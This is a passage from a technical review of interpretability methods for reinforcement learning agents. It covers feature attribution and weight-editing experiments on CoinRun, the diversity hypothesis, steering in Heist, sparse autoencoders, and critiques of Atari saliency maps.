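Attributions were stranger still on frames where the network's output was extreme. On the frame with the false buzzsaw, most features had substantial positive and negative contributions at once. The residual (the part outside the chosen features) was often large on such frames too. The researchers have no good explanation, but they suggest that features may interact in more complicated ways than usual, and that unusual frames have little influence on which features NMF finds because it gives every frame equal weight.

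This weakens the account of the false buzzsaw, which relies on comparing the sizes of blobs in a frame where the maps were unusual. The account is still plausible, since the character was the right colour and shape to be confused with a saw. Recolouring the character and checking whether the value returned to 94% would give much better evidence.

### What a few chosen episodes can show

If the researchers read the false coin correctly, that single episode is enough to show that the coin feature can respond to part of the background. The failures also suggest specific experiments, such as removing the enemy in front of the saw.

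Chosen episodes are much worse evidence about what usually happens. If enemies often hide buzzsaws and the agent nearly always survives, a hidden saw explains the one death less well. To check this, one would have to count the successful runs too. Hindsight is also a problem, because someone who knows that the agent hit a saw will look for a reason it failed to avoid the saw, and can usually find one in a busy frame. A harder test would be to stop several recordings early and ask people to predict from the maps which runs will end in death.

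Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They consider the usual practice of interpreting a few isolated frames prone to after-the-fact storytelling and confirmation bias, so they average each object's saliency over a fixed set of frames and compare the averages with behaviour. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player hits a ball to destroy bricks, DQN agents placed about 60% of their saliency on the bricks by the end of training, compared with about 20% for PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN agents' scores collapsed and the PPO agents' scores hardly changed.

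The averages led to a prediction that could have failed, though this doesn't make every map trustworthy. Most of the CoinRun episodes lack such a prediction, so they are best treated as leads to investigate.

### Five kinds of agent in 2025

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* compared five agents on CoinRun. One was a DQN, which learns to estimate the future reward of each action, and another was an ordinary PPO agent. The other three also received rewards for curiosity. One used the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards an agent when it fails to predict what its next observation will be like. Another used random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent when a trained network fails to predict the output of a fixed random network, as tends to happen on unfamiliar frames. The fifth combined RND with PPO and a transformer, a network that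 relates different parts of the image to one another.

The study made Grad-CAM and LRP maps at five points in training. Grad-CAM takes the channels $A^k$ of a convolutional layer and gives each a weight $w_k$, the average gradient of the chosen output $y$ over all positions in that channel. The map is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k\Big), \qquad w_k = \text{average over } (i,j) \text{ of } \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

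Because each channel has a single weight, the method can't assign the same channel a positive effect in one part of the screen and a negative effect in another.

LRP usually divides each unit's share of the output among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Beylier and colleagues chose LRP as their main method because its maps tend to be sharper than gradient maps and it needs less computation than perturbing the image many times.

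According to the 2025 study, the ICM agent's maps gradually concentrated on platform edges and collectible objects, while the DQN's maps remained noisy and often highlighted the wrong places. The study also reports how much area the Grad-CAM maps covered and how varied each agent's trajectories were.

| Agent | Grad-CAM coverage | Trajectory entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | 37.6% | 4.91 |
| Transformer with RND | 35.2% | 4.67 |
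| RND | 33.0% | 4.38 |
| PPO | 31.5% | 4.01 |
| DQN | 28.1% | 3.73 |

The study concludes that curiosity leads to broader attention and better internal representations, but the evidence for this is thin. The table gives one number per agent with no spread across repeated training runs, so readers can't tell whether a difference of two or three percentage points would appear again in a second run. The DQN's saliency is also described inconsistently, as narrow in the introduction but broad and diffuse in the results. And broad coverage isn't obviously better, since the strong agent described above had its contributions concentrated in a few places.

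The evidence about internal representations has a more basic problem, because the network used to measure them never receives the agent's activations. The study trained this separate network, a variational autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the frames each agent had collected. Clear reconstructions may therefore mean only that an agent visited places whose frames are easy to reconstruct.

The maps are hard to interpret because the study doesn't specify which output they explain, and a DQN doesn't represent its policy or value function in the same form as a PPO agent.

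The small amount of training also limits the results. Each agent trained for one million steps on ten levels. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual Procgen budget as 25 million steps on 200 levels in the easy setting and 100 million steps on 500 levels in the hard one. The agent from the earlier sections trained for around two billion steps. With only ten levels, an agent can do well by memorising the layouts, and even agents trained on 100 levels had features that were hard to interpret.

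The DQN's rewards stayed low and flat throughout, so its noisy maps may accurately reflect an agent that hadn't learned to play. The study is therefore best read as a comparison of early learning on a few levels. It provides little evidence about what a competent CoinRun agent responds to, and it reports no experiments that changed the game or the networks to test the maps.

### Other inspections of Procgen agents

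Trumpp and colleagues compared Procgen agents at screen resolutions from 48 to 112 pixels across. In their gradient maps, the policy's saliency concentrated more on important objects at higher resolutions. The standard IMPALA network tended to produce more diffuse saliency than a version that averages each channel over the whole image before the final layers. A diffuse map of an ordinary 64-pixel CoinRun agent may therefore partly reflect the resolution and network design, not just what the agent has learned.

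An agent can also be built to limit which information reaches its policy. In *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) trained Procgen agents that can switch off connections between parts of the image. In most experiments, a penalty pushed the network to keep only about 5% of the possible paths from the image to the output open. A map of the open paths shows which information can reach the policy more directly than an estimate made after training, but information that gets through may still have no effect on the action.

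Horsch and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coin at the far right of a level. They highlight the areas around the character, to its right and around the coin as sufficient for deciding to move right. But if the coin is always on the right, an agent could make the same decision without the coin.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) found something similar in Ninja, a Procgen game in which the character jumps across ledges to a mushroom at the far right. In *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, they gave a PPO agent a module that sorts its internal states into eight groups, one of which corresponds to approaching the right edge and touching the mushroom. On consecutive frames, the agent's state entered this group when the right-hand wall appeared, whether or not the mushroom was visible. In one episode with the wall but no mushroom in view, the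 state stayed in the group while the agent moved back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

They tested a similar suspicion in Jumper, where the character looks for a carrot using a radar in the corner of the screen. Removing the carrot from a frame left the state in the same group, which suggests that the grouping depended on the radar. This is stronger evidence than watching episodes, but the agent's actions might still have changed even though the group did not.

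Zhang and colleagues also examined CoinRun and report that their observations closely matched those from Ninja, but they give no details. The obvious comparison would be between two CoinRun frames that show the end wall, one with the coin and one without.

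## Tests that changed the agent: edited weights and fewer training levels

If the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to avoid buzzsaws, deleting that feature should make it run into them. The researchers who trained the agent tested this in 2020 by editing the network's weights. They also trained new agents on fewer levels to find out why the network had features that people could name.

### Removing one feature

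Each NMF feature is a list of 32 weights, one per channel of layer 2b. Call this list $v$. To delete the feature, the researchers built the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying a list of activations $a$ by $P$ gives

$$Pa = a - \frac{v \cdot a}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

The subtracted term is the part of $a$ that points along $v$. Everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was.

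The researchers put $P$ into the weights of layer 3a, the next convolutional layer. This layer has a 5 × 5 filter with a 32 × 32 matrix of weights at each of its 25 positions. They multiplied each matrix by $P$, so the layer now computes what it would have if the feature had been absent. The network has no connections that skip a layer, so the feature can't reach the outputs by another route.

The edit nearly deletes a single channel, because the NMF features were close to single channels. For example, if a layer has three channels with activations (4, 5, 2) and the feature is exactly the second channel, $v = (0, 1, 0)$, the edit gives (4, 0, 2). If the feature also has a little weight on the first channel, $v = (0.1, 1, 0)$, the edit gives about (3.47, −0.35, 2), which is nearly the same. In the CoinRun network, deleting a channel completely would mean setting 800 of layer 3a's 25,600 weights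 to zero.

### What the edited agents ran into

The researchers made one agent without the buzzsaw feature and another without the feature for enemies moving left. They ran each on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent hit when it failed. For comparison, they ran the original agent on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several objects or other |
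|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and left deaths by enemies roughly unchanged. Removing the enemy feature made deaths by enemies more common and left deaths by buzzsaw roughly unchanged. This is strong evidence that the two labels are at least partly right, because an edit that simply damaged the agent's control would have increased both kinds of death.

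The researchers had found these features through their contributions to the value function, which plays no part in choosing actions after training. A map of the value function therefore can't show whether the policy uses the same channels. Deleting the features changed how the agent played, so the policy must use them.

Without the feature for enemies moving left, the agent also hit enemies moving right on 97 levels instead of 12. The researchers note that enemies can change direction, so an agent that ignores an approaching enemy may collide with it after it turns. Alternatively, the deleted channel may also help detect enemies moving right. Running the edited agent in a game where enemies never turn would distinguish between these explanations.

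The researchers report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. However, they counted only failures, so their table would not show whether an edited agent took longer to finish or jumped unnecessarily.

### How blind the agent became

The agent with invisible buzzsaws shows what complete blindness would look like. It still finished about two thirds of the levels, presumably because some levels have no saw in the way and because it sometimes jumped over one by luck. The share of the possible increase that the edit achieved is

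$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 0.39.$$

This is slightly generous, because a level ends at the first collision, so an agent that dies at one saw never reaches the next. If the risk of hitting a saw is spread evenly along a level, the share is about 35%. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit, but couldn't get beyond about 50% without affecting the agent's other abilities.

The network therefore has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. One candidate is the feature the researchers labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", which also responds to platforms without saws. Deleting it might well make the agent miss its landings, which would fit the difficulty of going beyond 50%. A map of the buzzsaw feature leaves out much of what keeps the agent away from buzzsaws, and an object the map doesn't mark can still affect the agent's actions.

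### The coin edit

Both reported edits concern hazards, so neither shows whether the agent's play depends on the coin feature. A similar edit for the coin would be harder to interpret.

On an ordinary level, an agent that just runs right reaches the coin whether or not its network detects it. So if deleting the coin feature left the failure rate unchanged, the agent might never have needed the coin, might detect coins in other ways, or might no longer detect the coin but bump into it anyway. A higher failure rate would be ambiguous too, because the coin feature also responds to the velocity square when the agent is moving right at full speed. Deleting the feature would remove some information about speed, and the agent might die for reasons unrelated to the coin.

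A better test would put the coin somewhere other than the end of the level and compare how often the agent collects it with and without the feature. The researchers published the weights of the original and edited agents, so others could run this test.

The edits also only made the agent worse. The researchers list as an open question whether editing can improve an agent. Improving one would be a harder test of how well they understand the network. For example, they could try to stop the critic from mistaking a yellow-brown background shape for a coin without making it miss real coins.

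### The diversity hypothesis

The readable features were mostly in layer 2b, which tracks objects, and the layers below and above it were much harder to read. The level generator varies the objects, while the game's visual patterns and rules vary little.

Based on this pattern, the researchers proposed that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as colours, objects or rules, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. They call this the diversity hypothesis.

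They argue for "only if" on the grounds that a network can succeed on unvaried data by memorizing it, so it doesn't need to develop general detectors, and they expect only general detectors to be interpretable. They are less confident in the "if" part, because variety alone won't produce a feature that the task doesn't need. They still expect the rule to hold very often, because in practice a lack of variety is what stops networks from generalizing.

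### Agents trained on fewer levels

To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each size, and measured how many unseen levels each agent completed. Two of the researchers then separately judged the eight features in each agent's interface, without being told how many levels the agent had trained on. They checked whether each feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its effect on the value made sense.

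The table gives the two training runs in order, separated by a slash. The average in the last column is over all four scores.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed (%) | Interpretable, researcher 1 (%) | Interpretable, researcher 2 (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8 / 64.1 | 52.5 / 15 | 8.75 / 3.75 | 20 |
| 300 | 67.0 / 67.6 | 22.5 / 13.75 | 8.75 / 6.25 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74.9 / 73.5 | 11.25 / 15 | 10 / 21.25 | 14 |
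| 3,000 | 89.9 / 90.4 | 45 / 23.75 | 26.25 / 45 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 / 97.4 | 90 / 53.75 | 56.25 / 72.5 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 98.7 / 98.9 | 75 / 90 | 90 / 83.75 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 / 99.4 | 91.25 / 96.25 | 70 / 77.5 | 84 |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so the low scores at the top of the table aren't due to a failure to learn. With 100 training levels, the value rose smoothly as the agent played, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left. The features it used for this responded to background objects that were irrelevant to the task. With so few levels, a distinctive background object could well be enough to identify where the agent is.

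The individual scores are very noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher gave 52.5% and the other 8.75%. At 10,000 levels, the first researcher was much more generous than the second about one agent and less generous about the other, so the gap isn't just a matter of one strict judge. (The scores are all multiples of 1.25%, which isn't possible if each of eight features simply passes or fails, so the judges probably gave partial marks.)

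Even so, the trend is larger than the noise. Eleven of the twelve scores for agents trained on 1,000 levels or fewer are below 25%, and all twelve scores for agents trained on 10,000 levels or more are above 50%.

The researchers admit that a judge could partly guess the number of training levels from how smooth the value graph was. They also admit that they found the judging tedious and stopped once the trend seemed clear, which favours the result they had by then. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

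Another problem is that the scoring rule builds in some link between interpretability and generalization. The judges marked a feature down if it gave background objects an effect on the value, since the background shouldn't matter. But an agent that has memorized its levels does use the background, and a feature that reliably detects one background shape describes that agent correctly. The score therefore partly measures whether an agent uses the features that a person would use to play well on new levels.

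Changing the number of levels also changed both generalization and interpretability, so the experiment can't show that one leads to the other. It would help to test an agent that generalizes well from few levels, perhaps one trained with stronger regularization (restrictions that discourage memorizing). If its features were still hard to read, the variety of the levels would matter for interpretability apart from its effect on generalization.

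*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) found that toy models stored individual data points when trained on little data and general features when trained on more. This resembles the difference between an agent that has memorized 100 levels and one that recognizes saws anywhere. It doesn't test the hypothesis, because the toy models didn't play a game and the experiment varied the amount of data rather than the kind of variety in it.

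The CoinRun researchers had also asked whether the uninterpretable features an agent learns from a game with little variety remain when the game becomes more varied. If they do, a map of the interpretable features would omit them. In the toy setting, such features seem able to remain. Adam Jermyn extended the toy model to data with repeated examples, and a LessWrong discussion of the paper reports that features for single data points then occurred alongside general features.

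### What never varied

The coin appears at many positions in the right half of the screen, so the diversity hypothesis predicts that the network will develop a coin detector that people can recognize. But the coin is always at the end of the level, and nothing in training specifically trains the network to represent it separately from the end wall. The network will probably develop a feature that everyone would label "Coin" but that may partly represent the end of the level.

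Training on more levels with the coin at the end wouldn't help, because the coin's position varies no more across 100,000 such levels than across 100. Varying the coin's position might help. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were less likely to learn the wrong goal when some training levels had randomly placed coins.

In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) studied how well CoinRun networks represent the coin when trained to predict the reward. Each network received two consecutive frames and predicted the reward, which was 10 if the character had just reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The networks weren't agents themselves, and he trained them on about 900,000 steps of play by an existing agent. On new data from the same source, their mean squared error was about 0.04, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average.

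Filan then edited by hand the images from 16 moments when the character reached the coin. The table shows the average predicted reward for two networks, one of which he had trained longer than the other.

| Images | 15 passes through the data | 40 passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin moved to the left | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed above the character, which jumps up to it | 0.15 | 0.3 |

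The character reaches the coin in all of these images, so the right answer is always 10. Some other edits did not appear to fool the networks, including removing the coin and continuing the platform past the coin, where the end wall would have been. The networks had therefore not just learned to recognize the wall. They seem to have learned what reaching the coin usually looks like, and failed when it looked different.

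This fits the diversity hypothesis, assuming the recorded agent nearly always reached the coin in a similar way. But the editing may have caused part of the failure, because ordinary frames are centred on the character and these edits put it in places where it never appears.

Filan also trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a layer's activations, to predict the distance between the character and the coin from the networks' hidden layers. On frames with the coin nearby, the best probes had an error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for guessing the average. He concluded that the networks had no accurate linear representation of the distance. But the same kind of probe also cut the error only by about half on networks trained to estimate distances between coloured dots. The probes may be a poor way to find distances, so the edited images are better evidence.

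### The simplified network in Heist

Other researchers have since trained the same five-layer design on Heist, a Procgen game set in a maze. The agent collects up to three keys, which open locks of the same colour, and then reaches a gem. The mazes vary, but the keys always come in the order blue, green, red. The simplified network needed an unlimited supply of mazes to learn the game, while the full-size network can learn from a limited set. The smaller design may therefore have a disadvantage that didn't show in CoinRun.

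After training, the researchers put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where it could go straight to the gem or to any key. It went for the blue key first 93% of the time. The order of the keys had never varied during training, and the agent kept to that order even when it no longer served a purpose.

The network's features were organized differently from those in CoinRun. A few channels in the first layer identified one kind of object with more than 90% accuracy. But in later layers, the keys and the gem all activated the same channels, and how strongly depended on which one was the target. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key 52% of the time.

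Changes this large may push the network outside its normal range and work through something it doesn't ordinarily use. Setting activations to zero gives better evidence, because zero is a normal value. When the activations were zeroed in the parts of the layer that correspond to three of the maze's four arms, the agent went into the remaining arm every time.

The weight edit from CoinRun would probably not work in Heist. Deleting a shared channel would affect the agent's response to every key, so it couldn't blind the agent to just one colour. Object positions in Heist vary a great deal, yet the later layers didn't develop one channel per object. The diversity hypothesis doesn't strictly require that, but the tidy features in layer 2b of the CoinRun agent may be due to the game as well as the variety of its levels. Most of the Heist results come from a single saved version of one network,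 so they may not hold for others.

This kind of control is also possible without a simplified network. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* examined an agent with 15 convolutional layers that Langosco and colleagues had trained on another Procgen maze game. Changing one activation out of tens of thousands could draw the agent towards a nearby location. This worked reliably when the location was in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere.

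### Sparse autoencoders

NMF can combine channels into only a few features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to find many more. It learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large set of units, only a few of which can be active at a time, so that each unit will ideally represent one thing.

The Heist researchers trained sparse autoencoders with four times as many units as the layer had channels. The agent played about as well with the reconstructed activations as with the real ones, so the reconstructions kept the information it needed to play. If the network had encoded distinct features for each key in shared channels, the autoencoders should have separated those features. Instead, single units again responded to several targets at different strengths.

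DuPlessie, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models*, applied the method to a DQN that plays Atari Ms. Pac-Man, and the results were clearer for some units. One unit was active on about 1% of frames, consistently when the character was moving left along the bottom of the screen, and it made the agent less likely to turn back. Another was active when the character was losing its last life, when the game ignores the player's input.

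These units only partly fit the diversity hypothesis. Ms. Pac-Man doesn't generate new mazes at random, but the network still had features that a person could name. The unit for the bottom of the screen is tied to one place, however, as one would expect from a network that wasn't trained on newly generated layouts. The unit for the last life is harder to explain, because recognizing that moment can't improve the agent's score.

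DuPlessie chose these two units as representative and interpreted them by watching when they were active. About 80% of the autoencoder's 2,048 units were never active in 1,000 test games. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (2026), DuPlessie again found many such dead units and suggests that the method needs more adaptation to suit reinforcement learning.

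## Tests that changed the game: saliency maps checked against interventions in Atari

Another kind of test changes the game instead of the agent's weights. Atrey and colleagues used it to check saliency maps for agents that played Atari games in December 2019, about a year before the CoinRun study. They concluded that a map can suggest an explanation of what an agent does but can't establish one.

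### Forty-six claims and three tests

They first looked at how other researchers used the maps. They reviewed 90 papers that cited the original work on four kinds of map, and collected 46 claims about agents from 11 of them.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
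| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

Every claim equated a salient region with what the agent was focusing on. Forty also offered explanations of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with evidence beyond the map. Annasamy and Sycara made two of those three. They suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, so they put an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. They also inverted a formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent still shot from the left. Rupprecht and colleagues made the third claim. They suspected that their agent for the submarine game Seaquest hadn't learned to surface for oxygen, so they watched more games, and it mostly died of suffocation.

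*Learn to Interpret Atari Agents* (2018), by Yang and colleagues, accounts for 17 of the 46 claims in the published list, and none of those 17 were tested. Leaving that paper out raises the tested share only from 7% to 10%, so the criticism that few claims are tested still holds.

Atrey and colleagues call many of the explanations subjective, because a saliency map doesn't define an idea such as "aiming" or provide a way to measure it. They call some unfalsifiable, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had misunderstood a diver as an enemy and shot at it. It is hard to say what observation would count against "misunderstood". Another example is the claim that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. People also assume that the network divides the screen into the same objects they see, such as a ball and a paddle.

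Atrey and colleagues recommend making claims based on saliency maps testable by stating them in a fixed form that names the salient concept, the learned representation and the resulting behaviour. In Breakout, "the agent aims at tunnels" becomes "the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel". A researcher can then test this claim by creating a tunnel, moving it and observing how the agent responds.

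### Changing the picture and changing the game

An Atari game keeps a state (positions, speeds, the score) and draws a picture from it. The agent's network receives only the picture. To make a perturbation map, a researcher changes the picture after the game has drawn it, for example by blurring an enemy. The enemy stays in the same place in the game's state, but the network receives a picture that the game would never draw. If the researcher instead moves the enemy in the game's state, the game draws an ordinary picture with the enemy somewhere else.

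Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by what they change.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the screen along a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Moving the player's character to a new position |

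In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" treatment is one that unintentionally alters other relevant things besides its target. The class an intervention belongs to depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving an enemy preserves the concept "an enemy is present" but alters "an enemy is close". Most saliency methods rely on distortions, but people use them to make claims about concepts, so Atrey and colleagues think semantics-preserving changes are the more suitable test.

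The researchers changed the game state with Toybox, a set of Atari games rewritten to allow this. They trained their agents with A2C, an actor-critic method like PPO but without clipping, and made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps from the same altered states. They measured an object's saliency as the average saliency in a box around it.

### Tunnels in Breakout

Breakout agents often knock a hole through the wall of bricks and send the ball through it to the top layers. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that their agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, because the hole becomes salient and stays salient until the tunnel is finished.

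Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the agent had learned to recognize tunnels, a saliency map should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. To test this, they shifted the pattern of bricks sideways. Saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency around the tunnel still didn't match the original.

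This is good evidence against a general tunnel detector, but weaker evidence against the claim that the agent aims at the tunnels it usually digs, because an agent that always digs on one side only needs to recognize a tunnel there. The claim is also partly about behaviour, but the test measured saliency, and Atrey and colleagues don't report where the agent sent the ball after the bricks had moved.

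### The score in Amidar

Amidar resembles Pac-Man in that the character has to travel every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might be using the score to tell how far it is along a memorized route.

Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and averaged 50 runs of each over the first 1,000 steps. The agent earned less reward, by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score over time stayed close to the original. They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency.

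| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the largest of these correlations means that one change accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of the object-map correlations are statistically insignificant, but in their table only the fixed score's correlation is insignificant. With 1,000 steps, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant. They also set saliency to zero after a death, which by itself links low saliency to low reward, so the real connection may be even weaker.

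Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency underdetermines behaviour, since the same map can accompany good play and bad. That seems right, but their result also partly supports the maps. The maps highlighted the score, and changing the score changed how the agent played, so the network did respond to it. The maps couldn't show what the network used the score for. An agent that used the score to look up its route would respond to whatever number was displayed and make mistakes when that number was wrong, which is roughly what happened.

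### Enemies in Amidar

To Atrey and colleagues, enemies seemed to become more salient in the maps as they approached, as one might expect from an agent that has learned to avoid them. They measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then intervened by moving enemies nearer and farther. A negative correlation in the table means that nearer enemies were more salient.

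| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, ordinary play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues report no correlation even in ordinary play. This is nearly true for the object maps, where only enemy 4 shows a clear correlation. The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which would fit its p-value of 0.35. But the claim is false for the perturbation maps, where all five enemies were more salient when they were near, with very small p-values.

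The perturbation maps are better evidence for the critique. They contain a pattern that looks like the agent watching for danger, but it mostly disappears when the experimenter sets the enemies' positions. Something else that varies during play, perhaps the part of the board the character is in, must have produced most of the pattern. The evidence is thin, however, because the published statistics imply only about 100 to 150 measurements for most of the moved enemies. For the gradient maps, every entry under intervention is exactly zero, including the p-values, which looks more like a failed measurement than the absence of an effect.

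### Should a map stay the same when the meaning does?

The case studies cover two games, apparently with one agent for each, so they can't establish how often saliency maps mislead. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary and present the method as their contribution.

A more serious problem is their assumption that saliency should stay constant when the concept does. Take the function from earlier, $F(a) = \min(a, 1)$, and let $a$ be the activation of a tunnel detector. Suppose a tunnel on the left gives $a = 2$ and one on the right gives $a = 1$. The output is 1 for both, so the agent treats the two tunnels alike. Now blur the tunnel, and let the blur lower the activation by 0.5. On the left the output is still 1, and the saliency is 0. On the right the output falls to 0.5, and the saliency is

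$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5)^2 = 0.125.$$

The map has changed while the agent's behaviour has stayed the same. A map that fails to follow a tunnel is therefore a reason to doubt the claim about the agent, but refuting that claim would require measuring what the agent does.

Changing the game's state can also produce images that are unfamiliar to the network. For example, a score that counts down from 3,000 never occurs in normal play of Amidar, so the network has had no training on it, even though the game draws it correctly.

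Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that Atrey and colleagues relied on people inspecting maps both to form the hypotheses and to check them. The objection is fair for Breakout but less so for Amidar, where the checks were calculations over boxes on the screen.

### Maps that explain one action

Some of the trouble may come from how a map scores the effect of a change. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) proposed a different score, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), to address maps that mark things irrelevant to the chosen action. The paper appeared in the same month as the critique, so it isn't a reply.

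One example is a chess position in which White's best move traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so the older formulas mark it. SARFA starts by turning the estimated rewards $Q$ into shares with a softmax:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a),$$

where $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $s'$ is the state after the change. If every action loses equally, $\Delta p$ is zero. SARFA then checks whether the change rearranged the other actions among themselves. It compares their shares before and after with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is zero when nothing has moved, and combines the two parts:

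$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Suppose an agent estimates a reward of 2 for jumping, 1 for running and 0 for waiting, so it jumps. The table gives the saliency of three objects under each formula.

| Rewards after removing the object | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 (all fall equally) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
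| 0, 1, 0 (only jumping falls) | 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 2, 1, 3 (only waiting rises) | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

SARFA leaves out objects that affect every action equally. This helps explain a move but would be unsuitable for explaining a forecast. If a coin in CoinRun made every action look better by the same amount, a SARFA map would omit it.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players, with or without a saliency map of the position. Players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map, 41% with maps by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with maps by the method of Iyer and colleagues. Puri and colleagues describe the Iyer maps as marginally better than none, which contradicts their own table. They also compared the maps with the pieces that three experts marked as important in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched the experts' choices best.

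Both experiments test whether maps help people or match their judgement, which a map can do without accurately reflecting how the program computes its choices. For Atari games, Puri and colleagues offer only example pictures, made by perturbing pixels as before.

### Randomized networks and uncovered pixels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests whether an image classifier's saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and redrew the map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing much of what the network learned.

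Huber and colleagues ran this test on Atari agents with five perturbation methods, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. Most of the methods passed. However, the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method changed little when the output layer was randomized, which is a bad sign because that layer affects the decision most directly. Replacing the blur with black circles barely helped, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps depend far more on the output layer. The problem was therefore the scoring formula, as Puri and colleagues had also argued.

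Passing that test shows only that a map depends on the weights, so Huber and colleagues also tested faithfulness. They covered the whole frame, uncovered it 84 pixels at a time starting with the most salient, and recorded how fast the agent's original output returned. With a faithful map, the output should return quickly, which gives a high score. For comparison, they also uncovered pixels in the order given by random maps. The table shows their average scores for Pac-Man, omitting the variants of one method, LIME.

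| Output and cover | Black patches | Blur | SARFA | RISE (random masks) | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, black cover | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Chosen action, black cover | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Value, random-colour cover | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
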